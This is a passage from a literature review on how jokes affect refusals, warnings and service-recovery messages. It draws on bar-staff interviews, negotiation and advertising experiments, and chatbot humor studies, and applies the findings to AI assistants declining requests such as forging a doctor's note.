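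The interviews show why staff avoid refusing directly. Rebecca said that her employers had told staff to earn their tips through friendly banter. Charlotte put up with comments and slaps from regulars without complaining because she believed her manager would rather lose her than a customer who spent money. Lauren, by contrast, said that she backed her staff and made offending customers leave, and that her bar had no problem with harassment. Her account is not impartial, but it suggests that enforcement matters more than tone.

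Minnotte and Legerski (2026) found similar pressures when they interviewed 31 restaurant servers for *In the Heat of the Moment*. The servers feigned laughter, avoided the customer, hid their feelings and guarded personal information. They did this to protect the customer's experience, and sometimes to push back subtly. Feigned laughter is an even weaker refusal than a joke-only reply because it sounds like approval to the customer. In The Nation's *‘It Becomes Your Job to Provide the Girlfriend Experience’*, a server named Meredith describes learning to laugh off a chef's remarks as "a survival thing". Another chef told her that the first chef also made sexual comments about her behind her back. Laughing got her through the shift, but nothing in her account suggests that it discouraged him.

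The fact that experienced staff use humor doesn't show that it works. Waudby and Poulston's *Sexualisation and Harassment in Hospitality Workplaces* found that ways of coping developed with age and experience, not through training. Staff may have learned what is effective, but they may equally have learned what is safe for their income. Most of the women in Waudby's thesis had also worked in the industry for more than five years, so workers who had tried banter, found it useless and quit would be missing.

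### Patients and other agitated people

Nurses have to do many things that threaten a patient's face, such as washing an adult who would rather wash himself. Grainger's study of verbal play covered three nurse-patient interactions, so it can show how a joke works in its setting but not how often joking helps. As with the manager's order, the nurse may joke about the bath, but it usually goes ahead.

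Humor is harder to use in de-escalation, which means calming an agitated person, mainly by talking, before anyone gets hurt or staff resort to restraint. A joke might ease the tension, but only if the hearer takes it as friendly, which is hard for a frightened or furious patient. Grainger's three cases are not enough to show whether jokes more often ease the tension or make it worse.

Bar work offers a rough comparison. *Femininity work* (Coffey, Farrugia and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 12 Australian bar workers, eight women and four men, about handling potentially violent customers. Several women described being direct. Candice would step into a fight and tell a man to settle down and get out, and Jenny put herself between the people fighting. Stan, a male bar worker, said that acting like a man's "buddy" fails when the man is determined to fight, and may only provoke him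 to say that you're not his mate. Joking with a customer is not the same as befriending him, but it is a similar bid for friendship and could fail for the same reason.

This doesn't prove that directness is better. Jenny believed directness worked because men did not want to be known for hitting a woman, a protection that software lacks. It also failed badly once, when Felicity ejected a man for punching someone. He kept coming back for six months and threatened to rape her.

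Bell, writing about how speakers keep jokes from failing, points out that conversation almost never requires humor. Anyone unsure whether a joke is appropriate can stay serious. An assistant loses little by staying serious with a user who is distressed or already furious.

### How an assistant's position differs

A bartender who laughs off a remark may be protecting her tips, her job or her safety. An AI assistant risks none of these, so it lacks the main reason staff have for avoiding a clear no. The remaining reason to joke is the effect on the user, and a joke can have that effect even when it comes with a clear no.

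Several of Waudby's interviewees accepted remarks from regulars that they would not have accepted from strangers, because they knew the person. An assistant also lacks this kind of history with a new user. Familiarity did not guarantee respect for limits, though, since some of the harassers were regulars who felt they could do as they pleased.

Text also removes timing as a cue. Between people, a silence of two-tenths of a second can signal that a refusal is coming, but a pause before a chatbot's reply may only mean that the system is slow. People are therefore more likely to genuinely misunderstand a joke-only reply in a chat window than in person, even if Kitzinger and Frith are right about conversation between people.

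Misreading a refusal because it suits the listener is probably less of a problem with chatbots. The excuse is useful to someone who may have to justify himself to friends, a manager or a court, but a user alone with a chatbot seldom has to justify asking twice. He can understand the refusal and still push again because he thinks the assistant might give way.

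## Experiments on joking while bargaining, warning or disclosing

An experiment can isolate the effect of a joke by giving two groups the same message and adding the joke for only one. Interviews and recordings cannot isolate it, because a bartender who banters with a pushy customer probably also differs from one who doesn't in experience, temperament and the kind of bar she works in.

The experiments closest to a joking refusal involve sellers naming a price, advertisers warning of a danger and job candidates answering questions. None of these people refuses a request, although the seller comes close, because naming a final price means rejecting lower offers.

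### The pet frog

O'Quin and Aronoff (1981) asked people to haggle over the price of a painting with a seller who was secretly working for the researchers. At one point the seller made an offer, either plainly or with a joke: "my final offer is $100, and I'll throw in my pet frog". Buyers who heard the joke agreed to pay more, on average, than buyers who didn't.

The seller who joked had taken a position, and the buyer moved toward it, which is the outcome an assistant's refusal is meant to produce. The seller also named a price and called it final, so the frog line resembles a joke paired with a clear no. The result doesn't support replying with only a joke, because a seller who mentioned the frog but no price would not have made an offer.

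O'Quin and Aronoff found that buyers' liking for the funny seller did not fully explain the effect. They suggested that the joke showed the seller wasn't taking the sale too seriously, so the buyer could pay more without feeling beaten. In the terms of politeness theory, the joke protected the buyer's face. *Practical Humor*, a chapter of *Humor 101*, offers another interpretation. It says the joke implies that the two sides are so close that a frog could make up the difference, and that it would be silly to lose the deal over a few dollars.

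If that second interpretation is right, a joke could weaken a refusal. A seller is happy for the buyer to think they have nearly agreed. But if an assistant that will never forge a doctor's note makes a joke that suggests it might, the user has a reason to keep asking. The face-saving explanation applies better to refusals, since a user who drops his request after a joke needn't feel told off.

Another difference is that the buyer who gives in gets a painting, while the user who accepts a refusal doesn't get the note he asked for.

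### Other jokes in negotiation

In most later experiments, a joke helped the person who made it. Garnier, Hamstra and colleagues (2024), in *A little humor goes a long way?*, asked 589 people to imagine selling a wardrobe on an online marketplace. A buyer made them an offer, with or without a joke. The offer was accepted by 82% of those who got the joke and 62% of those who didn't.

This experiment is closer to a chatbot exchange than the painting experiment is, because the two sides are strangers who deal with each other once, through a screen. The joke made no difference to how impertinent the buyer seemed, though the researchers had thought sellers might find it impertinent. It did make the buyer seem friendlier, which appeared to explain the extra acceptances. That conflicts somewhat with the painting experiment, where liking was not enough to explain the higher price. Perhaps friendliness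 matters more when the seller has only a single message to judge by.

But the joker in this experiment was asking for something, so the equivalent in a conversation with an assistant is the user, who might well add a joke to his second request for the note. The experiment suggests that joking helps people get a request accepted, but it doesn't show that joking helps them refuse one. The sale was also imaginary, so the seller lost no money by accepting a low price.

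Kurtzberg, Naquin and Belkin (2009) studied e-mail negotiations in two experiments, one with 122 executive MBA students and the other with 216 MBA students. In the first experiment, pairs that began with something funny trusted each other more, were more satisfied and reached deals with a higher combined value. The side that started the joking also did better individually. The researchers attributed the joint gain to issues on which both sides wanted the same thing, which pairs explored more fully after a friendly start. A firm refusal has no such hidden agreement to discover. The joke also came before anyone had taken a position, so the result applies more to an assistant that is pleasant throughout a conversation than to one that jokes while refusing.

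One study of real sales does involve refusals. Mulkay, Clark and Pinch (1993) analyzed videos of a salesperson and a potential customer in a camera store. According to *Practical Humor*, the two met several times and used jokes to ease the tension after turning down offers. The joking evidently didn't end the relationship or the bargaining. That is ideal for a salesperson, but critics of joking predict the same result as a problem for an assistant, with users cheerfully asking again after it has refused to help with something dangerous.

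Jokes can also signal toughness. *Sticks and Stones*, by Bitterly, Yip and Schweitzer, used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some tokens and neither gets anything if the other rejects the split. Participants made the offers after receiving a message from a partner who was working with the researchers. The researchers had deliberately misspelled "message" as "massage" on the screen, and in one condition the partner made fun of the experimenter's spelling before asking for an offer. With the joke, average offers rose from 5.4 tokens to 6.0, and participants felt closer to the partner. In another experiment, an offensive joke lowered offers from 5.1 to 4.3.

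The researchers argue that a little aggression shows a willingness to walk away, while laughing at an outsider brings the two players together. If so, a joke doesn't have to make the person telling it look soft. But the assistant's nearest equivalent to laughing at an outsider would be making fun of the user's boss. That would bring it closer to the user by siding with him against the person he wants to deceive.

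Some of the benefit may come from good mood alone. In *Humor Affects Fairness Considerations in the Gain and Loss Contexts*, participants looked at funny or unfunny pictures and then decided whether to accept splits that ranged from equal to very unequal. When dividing a gain, they accepted 67.6% of offers after funny pictures and 61.9% after unfunny ones, but the pictures made no difference when they were dividing a loss. A man who was counting on his Friday off may well feel a refusal as a loss, so amusing him might not make him more willing to accept it.

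### Jokes and reasons

Many refusals include some persuasion. In the polite version of the doctor's note refusal, the assistant warns the user that he could lose his job and wants him to believe it.

Jokes don't reliably make people easier to persuade. Weinberger and Gulas (1992) reviewed the research and found five advertising studies in which humor helped, eight with mixed results or no effect, and one in which it hurt. In the studies of speeches and essays, humor helped overall in none, had neutral or mixed results in seven, and hurt in one. Markiewicz (1974) found that humor made a gentle sales pitch more persuasive but made a forceful one, which is more like a flat refusal, less persuasive.

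Humor may also change which parts of a message people notice. Mackie and Worth (1989) showed people either a comedy sketch from *Saturday Night Live* or a documentary about wine, then gave them arguments about gun control that opposed their views. Strong arguments persuaded the documentary viewers more than weak ones did. The comedy viewers were equally persuaded by both, but paid more attention to whether the speaker was an expert.

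If a joke in a refusal had the same effect, a good reason for refusing would persuade the user little more than a poor one, and the user's response would depend heavily on how much authority they grant the assistant. The effect would probably be small, though, because one line about handwriting is unlikely to change anyone's mood as much as a comedy sketch.

### Funny warnings

Message discounting means understanding a message but deciding that it is only a joke and so need not affect what one thinks or does. In a study of funny messages about social issues, Nabi, Moyer-Gusé and Byrne (2007) found that people who thought a message was funnier argued with it less in their heads but also discounted it more. A user might likewise object less to a joking "no" but still not treat it as settled.

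Public-safety advertisements are a practical test because their makers want people to laugh and then change their behavior. McGraw, Schiro and Fernbach raised the problem in *Not a Problem* (2015), and Schiro followed it with four studies in *Using Humor to “Sell” Good Life Choices* (2016). One ad compared drunk driving to kicking a sleeping grizzly bear, and another compared keeping prescription drugs within reach to having bear traps around the house.

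Schiro concluded that a funny ad makes the problem it describes seem less serious, which makes people less inclined to act. But people also like funny ads, and those who like an ad tend to find it more persuasive. In the first two studies these effects canceled out, and the funny ads were about as persuasive as the others.

Schiro found, however, that an attempt at humor could trivialize the message even when it wasn't funny, whereas the liking that made up for this came only with ads that people found very funny. A weak joke can therefore trivialize a message without gaining the liking that would make up for it. This matters for AI assistants, whose refusal jokes are often as weak as the one about "creativity circuits" that "did a backflip and fainted". Schiro still thought funny ads could be worthwhile, because people share them and they reach a larger audience. A larger audience doesn't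 help an assistant, which only needs to reach the person already reading its refusal.

The third study is the most relevant because everyone saw the same message, a morbid ad about texting while driving, designed around a tombstone. Some participants then listed reasons why the ad was serious, and others listed reasons why it was funny or both funny and serious. Those who had thought about it as at least partly funny reported weaker intentions to change than those who had thought about it as serious (4.79 versus 5.40 on a seven-point scale). Fewer of them chose to learn about apps that discourage texting at the wheel (49% versus 68%).

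The two groups did not differ reliably on other measures. They rated the problem as similarly serious, and about a third of each signed a pledge not to text and drive. Schiro describes the conclusions as tentative, partly because the exercise did not work as planned. Listing reasons why the ad was funny barely made people find it funnier, and it made them like it less. Some of them may have been annoyed at having to look for humor in a tombstone.

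A warning also differs from a refusal in who has to act. The ad fails unless the driver changes his behavior, but the assistant can withhold the note whatever the user thinks of forgery. Making the message seem trivial harms a refusal mainly by encouraging the user to push again, which none of these studies measured.

### When the joke is about the rule

Experiments on sexist jokes show how humor can make a rule seem looser. Ford (2000) gave people sexist jokes, neutral jokes or serious sexist statements, then asked them to judge a story in which a male supervisor patronized a young woman at work. People who already held hostile attitudes toward women were more tolerant of the supervisor after the sexist jokes than after the neutral jokes or serious statements. The jokes had no such effect on people without those attitudes.

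In a follow-up, Ford, Wentzel and Lorion (2001) found that sexist jokes led people with hostile attitudes to think others were more tolerant of sexism, and to feel less guilty about behaving in sexist ways themselves. Ford and Ferguson (2004) built a theory on this work, arguing that disparaging jokes can make discrimination seem more acceptable to prejudiced people without changing their beliefs, because the jokes change their sense of what they can get away with.

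The jokes in these experiments were hostile, but a light joke about the forbidden thing could have a milder version of the same effect. If an assistant refuses to forge a sick note and adds "Your boss probably deserves one", a user who already thinks the forgery is harmless might take the joke as a sign that the assistant privately agrees. A user with doubts about the plan would have less reason to take it that way. The users who most want permission are therefore the most likely to read a joke as permission, and an assistant can't easily tell who they are.

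Ford also found that the effect disappeared when something prompted people to interpret the jokes seriously and critically. This is encouraging for refusals that pair a joke with a clear no, because "I won't" is such a prompt, though a much weaker one than an experimenter's instructions.

Irony weakens a message more directly. Dews, Kaplan and Winner (1995) compared literal remarks with ironic ones, such as telling someone who has played badly that it was a "great game". People found ironic criticism less insulting than direct criticism, and ironic compliments less positive than direct ones. If light humor has the same effect, it would make a refusal less unpleasant only by weakening the refusal itself.

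People don't always miss the serious point, though. Keltner and colleagues (1998) reported that when friends or partners tease each other about a bad habit, the one being teased usually explains or defends the habit instead of just laughing. A user who reacted like this would know the assistant had refused, and would tell it why he needs the note.

### What a joke does for the joker's standing

A joke also changes how people see whoever made it. In *Risky Business*, Bitterly, Brooks and Schweitzer ran eight experiments on whether joking raises or lowers a person's status, or the respect and esteem others give them. In one, a presenter recommended Switzerland for its mountains and, in the funny version, added that "the flag is a big plus". Participants later divided 25 points between themselves and the presenters to choose a team leader, and gave more to the presenter who had made the joke.

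Several of the experiments used a job interview. A manager asks a question, and the candidate gives a serious answer, an appropriate joke or an inappropriate one. The joke gets a laugh in some versions and fails in others. *The Interpersonal Consequences Of Humor* (Bitterly, 2018) gives the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, for a candidate asked what he would do if he won the lottery.

| Candidate's answer | Status | Competence | Confidence |
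|---|---|---|---|
| Serious answer | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Appropriate joke that gets a laugh | 4.6 | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| Appropriate joke that fails | 3.7 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| Inappropriate joke that gets a laugh | 3.7 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Inappropriate joke that fails | 3.0 | 2.3 | 5.3 |

The inappropriate joke, which was about sex, lowered the candidate's status even when it got a laugh. The appropriate joke raised status by 0.5 points if it worked and lowered it by 0.4 if it didn't, so it would raise status on average only if it worked more than about 44% of the time. The threshold was similar, at 40%, in another experiment, which asked for a creative use for an old tire. There, the serious answer scored 3.9 for status, the successful appropriate joke 4.8 and the failed one 3.3.

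Those odds may be reasonable for a charming candidate in a friendly interview. They are probably worse for an assistant, which has to amuse someone in the same message that disappoints them. Whether a joke is appropriate also depends on the situation. A mild line about handwriting is fine for someone who wants a day off, but it could be inappropriate for someone who wants a note because he is too depressed to work and hasn't said so.

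Joking did better on confidence, shown in the last column. Every joke made the candidate seem more confident than the serious answer did, even when the joke was inappropriate and nobody laughed. Bitterly and colleagues explain that joking is risky, so people assume that anyone who tries it must be confident. This somewhat supports the idea that users might take a joke alongside a clear refusal as a sign that the assistant is relaxed and won't change its answer.

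However, a confident negotiator may still be willing to compromise, and the participants did not rate whether the candidate would stick to his answer. A bad joke also made the candidate seem less competent, which matters if the user has to judge whether the assistant's reason for refusing is a good one.

### Admitting a weakness

An assistant sometimes refuses because it can't do what the user wants, such as open her bank account, and a joke might make it look less useless. Bitterly and Schweitzer ran four studies of people who reveal something about themselves with a joke. Bitterly introduces the studies with John F. Kennedy, who was asked how he had become a war hero and replied that it was involuntary, because "they sank my boat". Joking made people seem warmer and more socially skilled, and it reduced the damage that an unflattering disclosure did to how competent they seemed in general.

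But the effect on competence depended on whether the joke concerned a skill central to the person's job. This is a reason for caution about the most common kind of assistant joke, which blames a refusal on a comic breakdown. Writing is a core skill for an assistant, so a chatbot that jokes about being unable to write a story outline is making fun of the ability that users most need to trust.

Bitterly and Schweitzer found that people are less inclined to believe humorous disclosures. If the same is true of refusals, users might not believe an assistant that jokes while declining. The effect would have helped Kennedy, because listeners who doubted his joke might conclude that he had been braver than he admitted.

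### Reading tone in text

Most of these participants could see or hear the joker, or read that people had laughed, whereas someone typing to an assistant sees only the text of its reply.

Kruger and colleagues (2005) ran five experiments and found that people overestimate how well they convey tone by e-mail. When people sent a mix of serious and sarcastic statements, readers were not much better than chance at telling which were which, though the senders had expected them to do well. The researchers' explanation is that a sender "hears" the intended tone while writing and finds it hard to imagine the words without it.

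A similar mistake could affect people who design an assistant's refusals. A developer who has asked for a funny refusal knows before reading it that the reply is both funny and a refusal, but the user doesn't. He might miss the refusal if the reply is only a joke, or take a friendly joke for a sneer. "Friday will have to recover without one" is harmless to someone who wanted a long weekend, but it could sound contemptuous to someone who dreads going to work.

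These were mostly tests of sarcasm, which is unusually hard to recognize because the words mean the opposite of what the writer intends. Light humor usually doesn't work that way. In the wardrobe experiment, strangers who read a written joke found its author friendlier, so jokes can work in text. But refusing only through a joke is risky in text, because the reader may misjudge the tone and miss the refusal. If the assistant says directly "I won't write a forged doctor's note", the reader can misjudge the tone and still understand the refusal.

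### Why a joke can win a sale and weaken a warning

The bargaining experiments seem to favor joking and the warning studies seem to count against it, but the findings are compatible because they rest on different measures. Researchers record a concession that someone makes within minutes in the bargaining experiments, while in the warning studies they ask people how serious a problem seems and what they intend to do about it.

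A joke could produce both results by making everything seem a little less important. The buyer would then be more willing to pay a few extra dollars, and the driver to send one text. O'Quin and Aronoff thought the joke made the sale seem less serious. Schiro has a similar explanation for what goes wrong with funny warnings.

A joke in a refusal can make the user take the loss of a Friday off less seriously, which makes him more likely to drop the matter. It can also make him take the assistant's objection to forgery less seriously, and then he is more likely to ask again. The joke's content should make some difference, which is another reason to joke about the assistant or the day off and not about the deception. But if Schiro is right that any attempt at humor can trivialize a message, careful wording won't remove the risk completely.

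A buyer who has agreed to a price can't undo the sale by changing his mind, but a user who accepts a refusal can return an hour later and try again. The bargaining results are therefore better evidence about the user's next message than about what he does that evening, when the pleasant mood has gone and he still wants what the assistant refused. An experiment on joking refusals would need to count renewed attempts in later conversations as well as in the one where the joke appeared.

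Finally, the people who made concessions in these negotiations had an offer to accept. An assistant can do something similar by offering an alternative when it refuses: "I won't write a forged doctor's note. I can help you ask your manager for Friday off, and I'll throw in a subject line." The refusal comes first, in plain words. The joke accompanies the offer, as the frog did, and makes the alternative a little easier to accept.

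## Customer service: jokes in answer to complaints, failures and requests that cannot be met

Customer-service research is closer to the case of an AI refusal than the bargaining experiments are, because whoever makes the joke has also disappointed the customer and, in the newer studies, is often a chatbot. Marketing researchers call a disappointment such as a late parcel or a chatbot's wrong product recommendation a service failure. Whatever the company does to make up for it is called service recovery, and researchers have tested jokes as one form of recovery.

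Refusing a request is different from failing at it, though. A company regrets a failure and would repair it if it could, but an assistant that declines to forge a doctor's note has made no mistake to repair. The customer's return also means something different. After a failure, the company hopes that the customer will forgive it and come back, so researchers treat an intention to return as a success. After a refusal, it is fine if the user comes back with another task and bad if he comes back with the same one. Asking whether he would use the service again wouldn't distinguish between the two.

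The evidence therefore applies best to requests that the system cannot fulfill. A user who learns that the assistant cannot access her bank account is in much the same position as a customer whose order is out of stock. The evidence applies least to dangerous requests, where it matters most whether the user tries again.

### Complainers and onlookers

When a customer complains on social media, many other people may read the company's reply, and the company may care more about them than about the person complaining. Shin and Larson (2020), in *The Bright and Dark Sides of Humorous Response to Online Customer Complaint*, ran three experiments on these onlookers. A humorous reply made the company seem more exciting, because it came across as innovative and cool, but less trustworthy, because it came across as less sincere. The complaint's tone also mattered, and Shin and Larson advise companies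 to joke when the complaint is itself funny but not when it is neutral.

*How Do Observers React to Companies' Humorous Responses to Online Public Complaints?* (Béal and Grégoire, 2022) combined a field study of real replies with two main experiments. Onlookers liked and retweeted replies more, and were more willing to buy, when the company joked good-naturedly with the complainer than when it mocked them. Friendly jokes made onlookers as willing to buy as apologies and compensation did. Onlookers suspected the joking company of worse motives, but the joke amused them enough to make up for it.

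The case for joking is stronger when the complaint is rude. *Let's Laugh About It! Using Humor to Address Complainers' Online Incivility* (Béal, Grégoire and Carrillat, 2023) reports three main experiments in which onlookers were more willing to buy from companies that answered uncivil complaints with humor. The American Marketing Association's summary of the study, *How to Use Humor to Address Complainers Online*, adds that an apology and an explanation work better when the complaint is civil. It says this is because onlookers feel less committed to a rude complainer, so a joke in reply seems harmless to them.

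That explanation makes the result hard to apply to AI assistants. The joke succeeds because the audience doesn't much mind what happens to the complainer, but a user who is rude to an assistant is usually both the complainer and the only audience.

Two other experiments put people in the customer's position. *Jokes or justice?* (2025), a thesis from Radboud University in the Netherlands, assigned 199 people to read a company's reply either as the complainer or as an onlooker.

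The reply contained friendly humor, aggressive humor or no humor. Friendly humor could help with both groups and had a stronger effect on the complainers. Aggressive humor risked making both groups feel less fairly treated, less satisfied and less loyal.

Shin and Larson (2018), in *Comic Relief*, gave 183 people a funny or a plain email from a company after an imaginary failure. The funny email made the company seem more exciting and innovative, particularly to people who strongly like humor. It also made the company seem less honest, regardless of how much the reader liked humor.

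If a joking refusal also seems less honest, a developer couldn't solve the problem by having the assistant joke only with users who enjoy jokes.

### Whether a joke earns forgiveness

In *No laughing matter, or a secret weapon?*, Kobel and Groeppel-Klein (2021) tested humor by asking participants to imagine experiencing a service failure described in a short vignette. Self-deprecating humor made participants more lenient about the failure and gave them relief, which Kobel and Groeppel-Klein describe as a way of getting rid of anger.

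But a sincere apology or compensation helped more than a joke, unless customers found the joke particularly funny. The same researchers had reported this pattern a year earlier in *Humor in Service Failure Situations* (Kobel and Gröppel-Klein, 2020). In its two experiments, apologies and compensation did better than humor on average, but jokes that customers found very funny did better than either. Schiro's funny safety advertisements had a similar weakness.

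The result for very funny jokes should be read with caution because researchers can choose which customers read a joke but can't control who finds it hilarious. Those who laughed may have been less upset to begin with. An assistant also can't know beforehand that its joke will be very funny.

*The Perils of Using Self-Deprecating Humor in Service Recovery Communication* (2025) reports the opposite result. In two studies, a company's self-deprecating jokes could make customers uncomfortable, which made them less forgiving and less inclined to return. The effect was worse when the message seemed less benign. This may partly explain why the findings conflict, since a restaurant can probably joke about soup that arrives late but not about food poisoning.

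Even when nothing has gone wrong, customers don't always welcome jokes from staff. *Joking with customers in the service encounter has a negative impact* describes two experiments in which customers were less satisfied when employees told jokes. The jokes seemed irrelevant and left customers in a worse mood. But researchers at UNSW Sydney collected 537 responses from people who had just dealt with staff in real life, and found that humor helped, whatever the customer's own sense of humor.

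The university's account mentions a newsagency employee who had become a local legend for clowning with customers. Someone like that can choose when to joke, whereas participants in an experiment get the joke whether it suits them or not. An assistant instructed to make every refusal funny is more like the experiment.

### When a machine makes the joke

In three experiments, Shin, Bunosso and Levine (*The influence of chatbot humour on consumer evaluations of services*) found that humor raised customers' satisfaction with a chatbot but not with a human agent. Satisfaction rose because the joke made the chatbot seem more human and the conversation more interesting. Aggressive jokes could also make the conversation more interesting, but friendly ones raised satisfaction more. However, Dregger and colleagues found no such gain with their film-recommendation chatbot.

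Research on chatbot mistakes by Yuguang Xie and four colleagues at Hefei University of Technology in 2025 included four experiments with 1,919 people, according to *Humor makes it easier to forgive AI mistakes*, a summary in the newsletter Science Says. After a wrong recommendation, people were up to 47.8% more forgiving if the chatbot made fun of itself than if it didn't joke, and up to 33.9% more forgiving if it made a friendly joke. In after-sales service the gains were smaller, at 25.6% and 15.7%. These percentages presumably compare average ratings, not the number of people who forgave the chatbot.

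The benefit was stronger for small errors, such as recommending a sweater in the wrong color, and disappeared for serious ones, such as failing to pay a refund the customer was owed.

The newsletter's examples of these jokes include "My non-brain just froze" and "AI needs coffee too, let me try again". They suit a malfunction, because the customer should try again. This style earned the most forgiveness in these experiments, but it could be one of the worst for a boundary. If an assistant answered the request for a doctor's note with "My non-brain just froze", the user would have good reason to resend it, since frozen computers usually recover.

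Researchers also disagree about whether self-deprecation is the best style for a machine. *Self-enhancing or self-deprecating* (2025) describes three experiments with imperfect service robots. Customers were more willing to keep using a robot with self-enhancing humor, in which the speaker stays cheerful about their own troubles, than one with self-deprecating humor. They also found the self-enhancing robot more playful and more expert, and its advantage was larger in luxury hotels and standardized services. "My handwriting is far too legible" is closer to this style because it is a mock boast, and unlike the joke about fainting "creativity circuits", it doesn't suggest that the assistant is broken.

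A chatbot's joke can do worse than a proper apology. Seo (2024), in *Comparing the Effects of Courteous vs. Humorous Apologies for Chatbot Service Recovery*, asked 138 adults in Korea to imagine that a T-shirt they had ordered a week earlier hadn't arrived. They typed a question about the delivery into a working chatbot, which failed to help. One version apologized repeatedly and formally, while the other apologized in a breezy style with the Korean equivalent of "haha". Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 7. The last column below, calculated from Seo's results, divides each difference between the two versions by the typical spread of the scores.

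| Rating | Courteous apology | Humorous apology | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincerity | 3.03 | 2.13 | 0.68 |
| Satisfaction with the recovery | 2.38 | 1.97 | 0.37 |
| Intention to keep using the chatbot | 3.02 | 2.39 | 0.43 |

Participants were not very satisfied, understandably, since they still had no T-shirt. The gap in sincerity was the largest, and it seemed to explain the gaps in satisfaction and intention to continue. Once Seo took sincerity into account, the style of apology had no clear effect of its own on either.

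However, recipients found the humorous apology only moderately funny, rating its humor 3.87 out of 7. They rated its courtesy 2.03, compared with 4.10 for the courteous version. The experiment therefore compared a polite reply with a flippant one, and a funnier, more polite joke might have closed some of the gap.

Clausen, Kyhn and colleagues (2023) did include a plain reply in *Exploring Humor as a Repair Strategy during Communication Breakdowns with Voice Assistants*. They asked 30 people, mostly Danish computer-science students, to play music and podcasts through an Amazon Alexa speaker controlled by a researcher. Each person tried a plain version and one version for each of the four humor styles. In half the tasks, Alexa failed to understand the command and asked the person to repeat it, adding a joke in the humorous versions.

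Participants rated their satisfaction with how Alexa handled the error on a five-point scale. The plain version scored 4.32, the aggressive version 3.32 and the self-defeating version 2.95. The version of Alexa accounted for about 14% of the variation in these scores. The friendly version did not differ significantly from the plain one in satisfaction, perceived intelligence or likability, so light humor had no clear harm or benefit. With only 30 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect in either direction.

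Nineteen participants found the aggressive version funniest, but when asked which version they would most likely use in future, 13 chose the plain one and 11 the friendly one. Several complained that the joking replies were too long or too frequent, and one said that Alexa "should just do what she is told". Such complaints would probably be stronger about joking refusals, since a user who keeps repeating a request might have to read a joke each time.

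The participants also learned something that would be unhelpful at a boundary. Whenever they repeated a command that had failed, it worked.

Other research suggests why a joke might improve the mood without making a refusal easier to accept. *Chatbots in complaint handling* (Park, Fan and Wu, 2024) reports two experiments based on imagined complaints. Customers were more satisfied when they felt some control over the process and when the chatbot gave them a sense of dealing with someone. Humor strengthened the benefit of that sense but could weaken the benefit of feeling in control. Politeness theory would predict the same mixed effect in a refusal, where a joke shows goodwill but gives back no control.

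### Angry customers

If jokes help by making a chatbot seem human, they could backfire with angry customers. In *When Humanlike Chatbots Miss the Mark in Customer Service Interactions*, Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues first analyzed nearly 35,000 chat sessions between a mobile phone company's customers and its chatbot. When customers were angry, the chatbot's humanlike appearance lowered their satisfaction. The researchers found the same effect in an experiment with 201 people, some neutral and some angry.

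The next experiment involved 419 angry participants and varied whether the chatbot solved their problem. The humanlike chatbot led to a lower opinion of the company than the machinelike one did, but only when the chatbot failed to solve the problem. A further experiment with 192 people found that this happened because people expect a humanlike chatbot to perform better and hold it against the chatbot when it doesn't. In the fifth study, lowering those expectations before the chat reduced the negative reaction.

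Crolic and colleagues did not test jokes. But if a joke makes an assistant seem more human, as Shin and colleagues found, it might also raise an angry user's expectations. The penalty applied when the user's problem remained unsolved, as it does after a refusal.

One remedy Crolic and colleagues suggest is a joke. The chatbot of Slack, a workplace messaging service, introduced itself as a simple bot "with only a few tricks up my metaphorical sleeve". This joke comes before the customer has asked for anything, so it can lower expectations without making a later refusal sound unserious. It suits a system that can do very little. It would be misleading from an assistant that could write the doctor's note but won't, because it would make the refusal look like a lack of ability.

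For customers who are already angry, the American Marketing Association's *How Companies Can De-Escalate Angry Customer Complaints on Social Media* (2022) recommends active listening and empathy. Active listening means showing attention, for example by paraphrasing the complaint or adapting to the customer's way of speaking. The advice is based on controlled experiments and an analysis of the language in real complaints.

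An assistant can show that it understands a user's problem without granting the request. It might write, "You're exhausted and you've run out of leave. I won't forge a doctor's note, but I can help you ask for Friday off unpaid." A joke about doctors' handwriting wouldn't show that the assistant had understood the problem.

The finding that humor is a good answer to rude complaints was about onlookers' reactions, so it doesn't necessarily contradict this advice. A company that jokes with an abusive customer in public may please onlookers without calming the customer. Kobel and Groeppel-Klein did find that jokes relieved customers' own anger, but their participants were imagining a failure and were probably less angry than someone whose phone has stopped working.

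### Asking Alexa for the moon

Of these studies, the closest to a friendly refusal concerns requests that users don't mean seriously, such as asking Amazon's Alexa to buy them the moon. In *Evaluating Humorous Response Generation to Playful Shopping Requests*, Shapira, Kalinsky and colleagues tested whether a playful answer was better than the standard "I'm sorry, you can't buy that".

The researchers, several of them at Amazon, had online workers suggest 100 things that nobody could buy through an assistant. Other workers imagined asking for one of these things and rated the reply against the standard refusal, from much worse to much better, with three people rating each reply. Experts from a commercial voice assistant had written 33 of the replies by hand, and 26 of them (79%) were rated better than the standard refusal.

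Replies generated from templates beat it only 38.6% of the time. Replies from two language models, T5 and GPT-2, did so 15.3% and 9.2% of the time. Both models are far weaker than current assistants, so their scores are weak evidence of how well an assistant would joke now. The hand-written replies are a better guide to what a good joke can achieve.

Even among those replies, 61% split the three raters, with at least one finding the joke better than the standard refusal and at least one finding it worse. Across the study, raters also tended to disagree more about replies with higher average scores. An assistant that jokes while refusing will therefore please many users and annoy some, even if the joke is well written.

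Shapira and colleagues counted a reply as appropriate only if it showed that the item is impossible to buy, but one of the top-rated replies doesn't show this. When the user asks "Do you sell a street?", the assistant replies, "Would you like it to be one-way or two-way?", which, taken literally, implies that the street is for sale.

This joke-only reply does no harm because everyone knows that Alexa doesn't sell streets. But the user who wants a doctor's note can't be sure that a joke means no, because the assistant is clearly able to write the note. If it asked him "Would you like flu or bronchitis?", he might well pick one and wait.

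The playful shopper has also joked first, which fits Shin and Larson's advice to save humorous replies for humorous complaints. But an assistant can misjudge whether someone is joking, since a person who asks to buy happiness may be playing or may be unhappy. Shapira and colleagues warn about hurtful replies, such as answering a request for happiness with "Maybe you need to look better."

### When the company could say yes

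Companies also turn down requests they could grant, such as a refund a week after the deadline. This is a better comparison for many AI refusals than a lost parcel, because the company has made no mistake and intends to keep to its rule. In the nearest result, Xie and colleagues found that jokes stopped helping when a company failed to pay a refund it owed. But that customer had a legitimate grievance, which someone who missed the deadline doesn't have. Someone asking for a forged note has even less claim to one.

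The size of the loss probably matters in all three cases. A joke that makes up for a sweater in the wrong color may not help someone who is counting on the money or on having Friday off.

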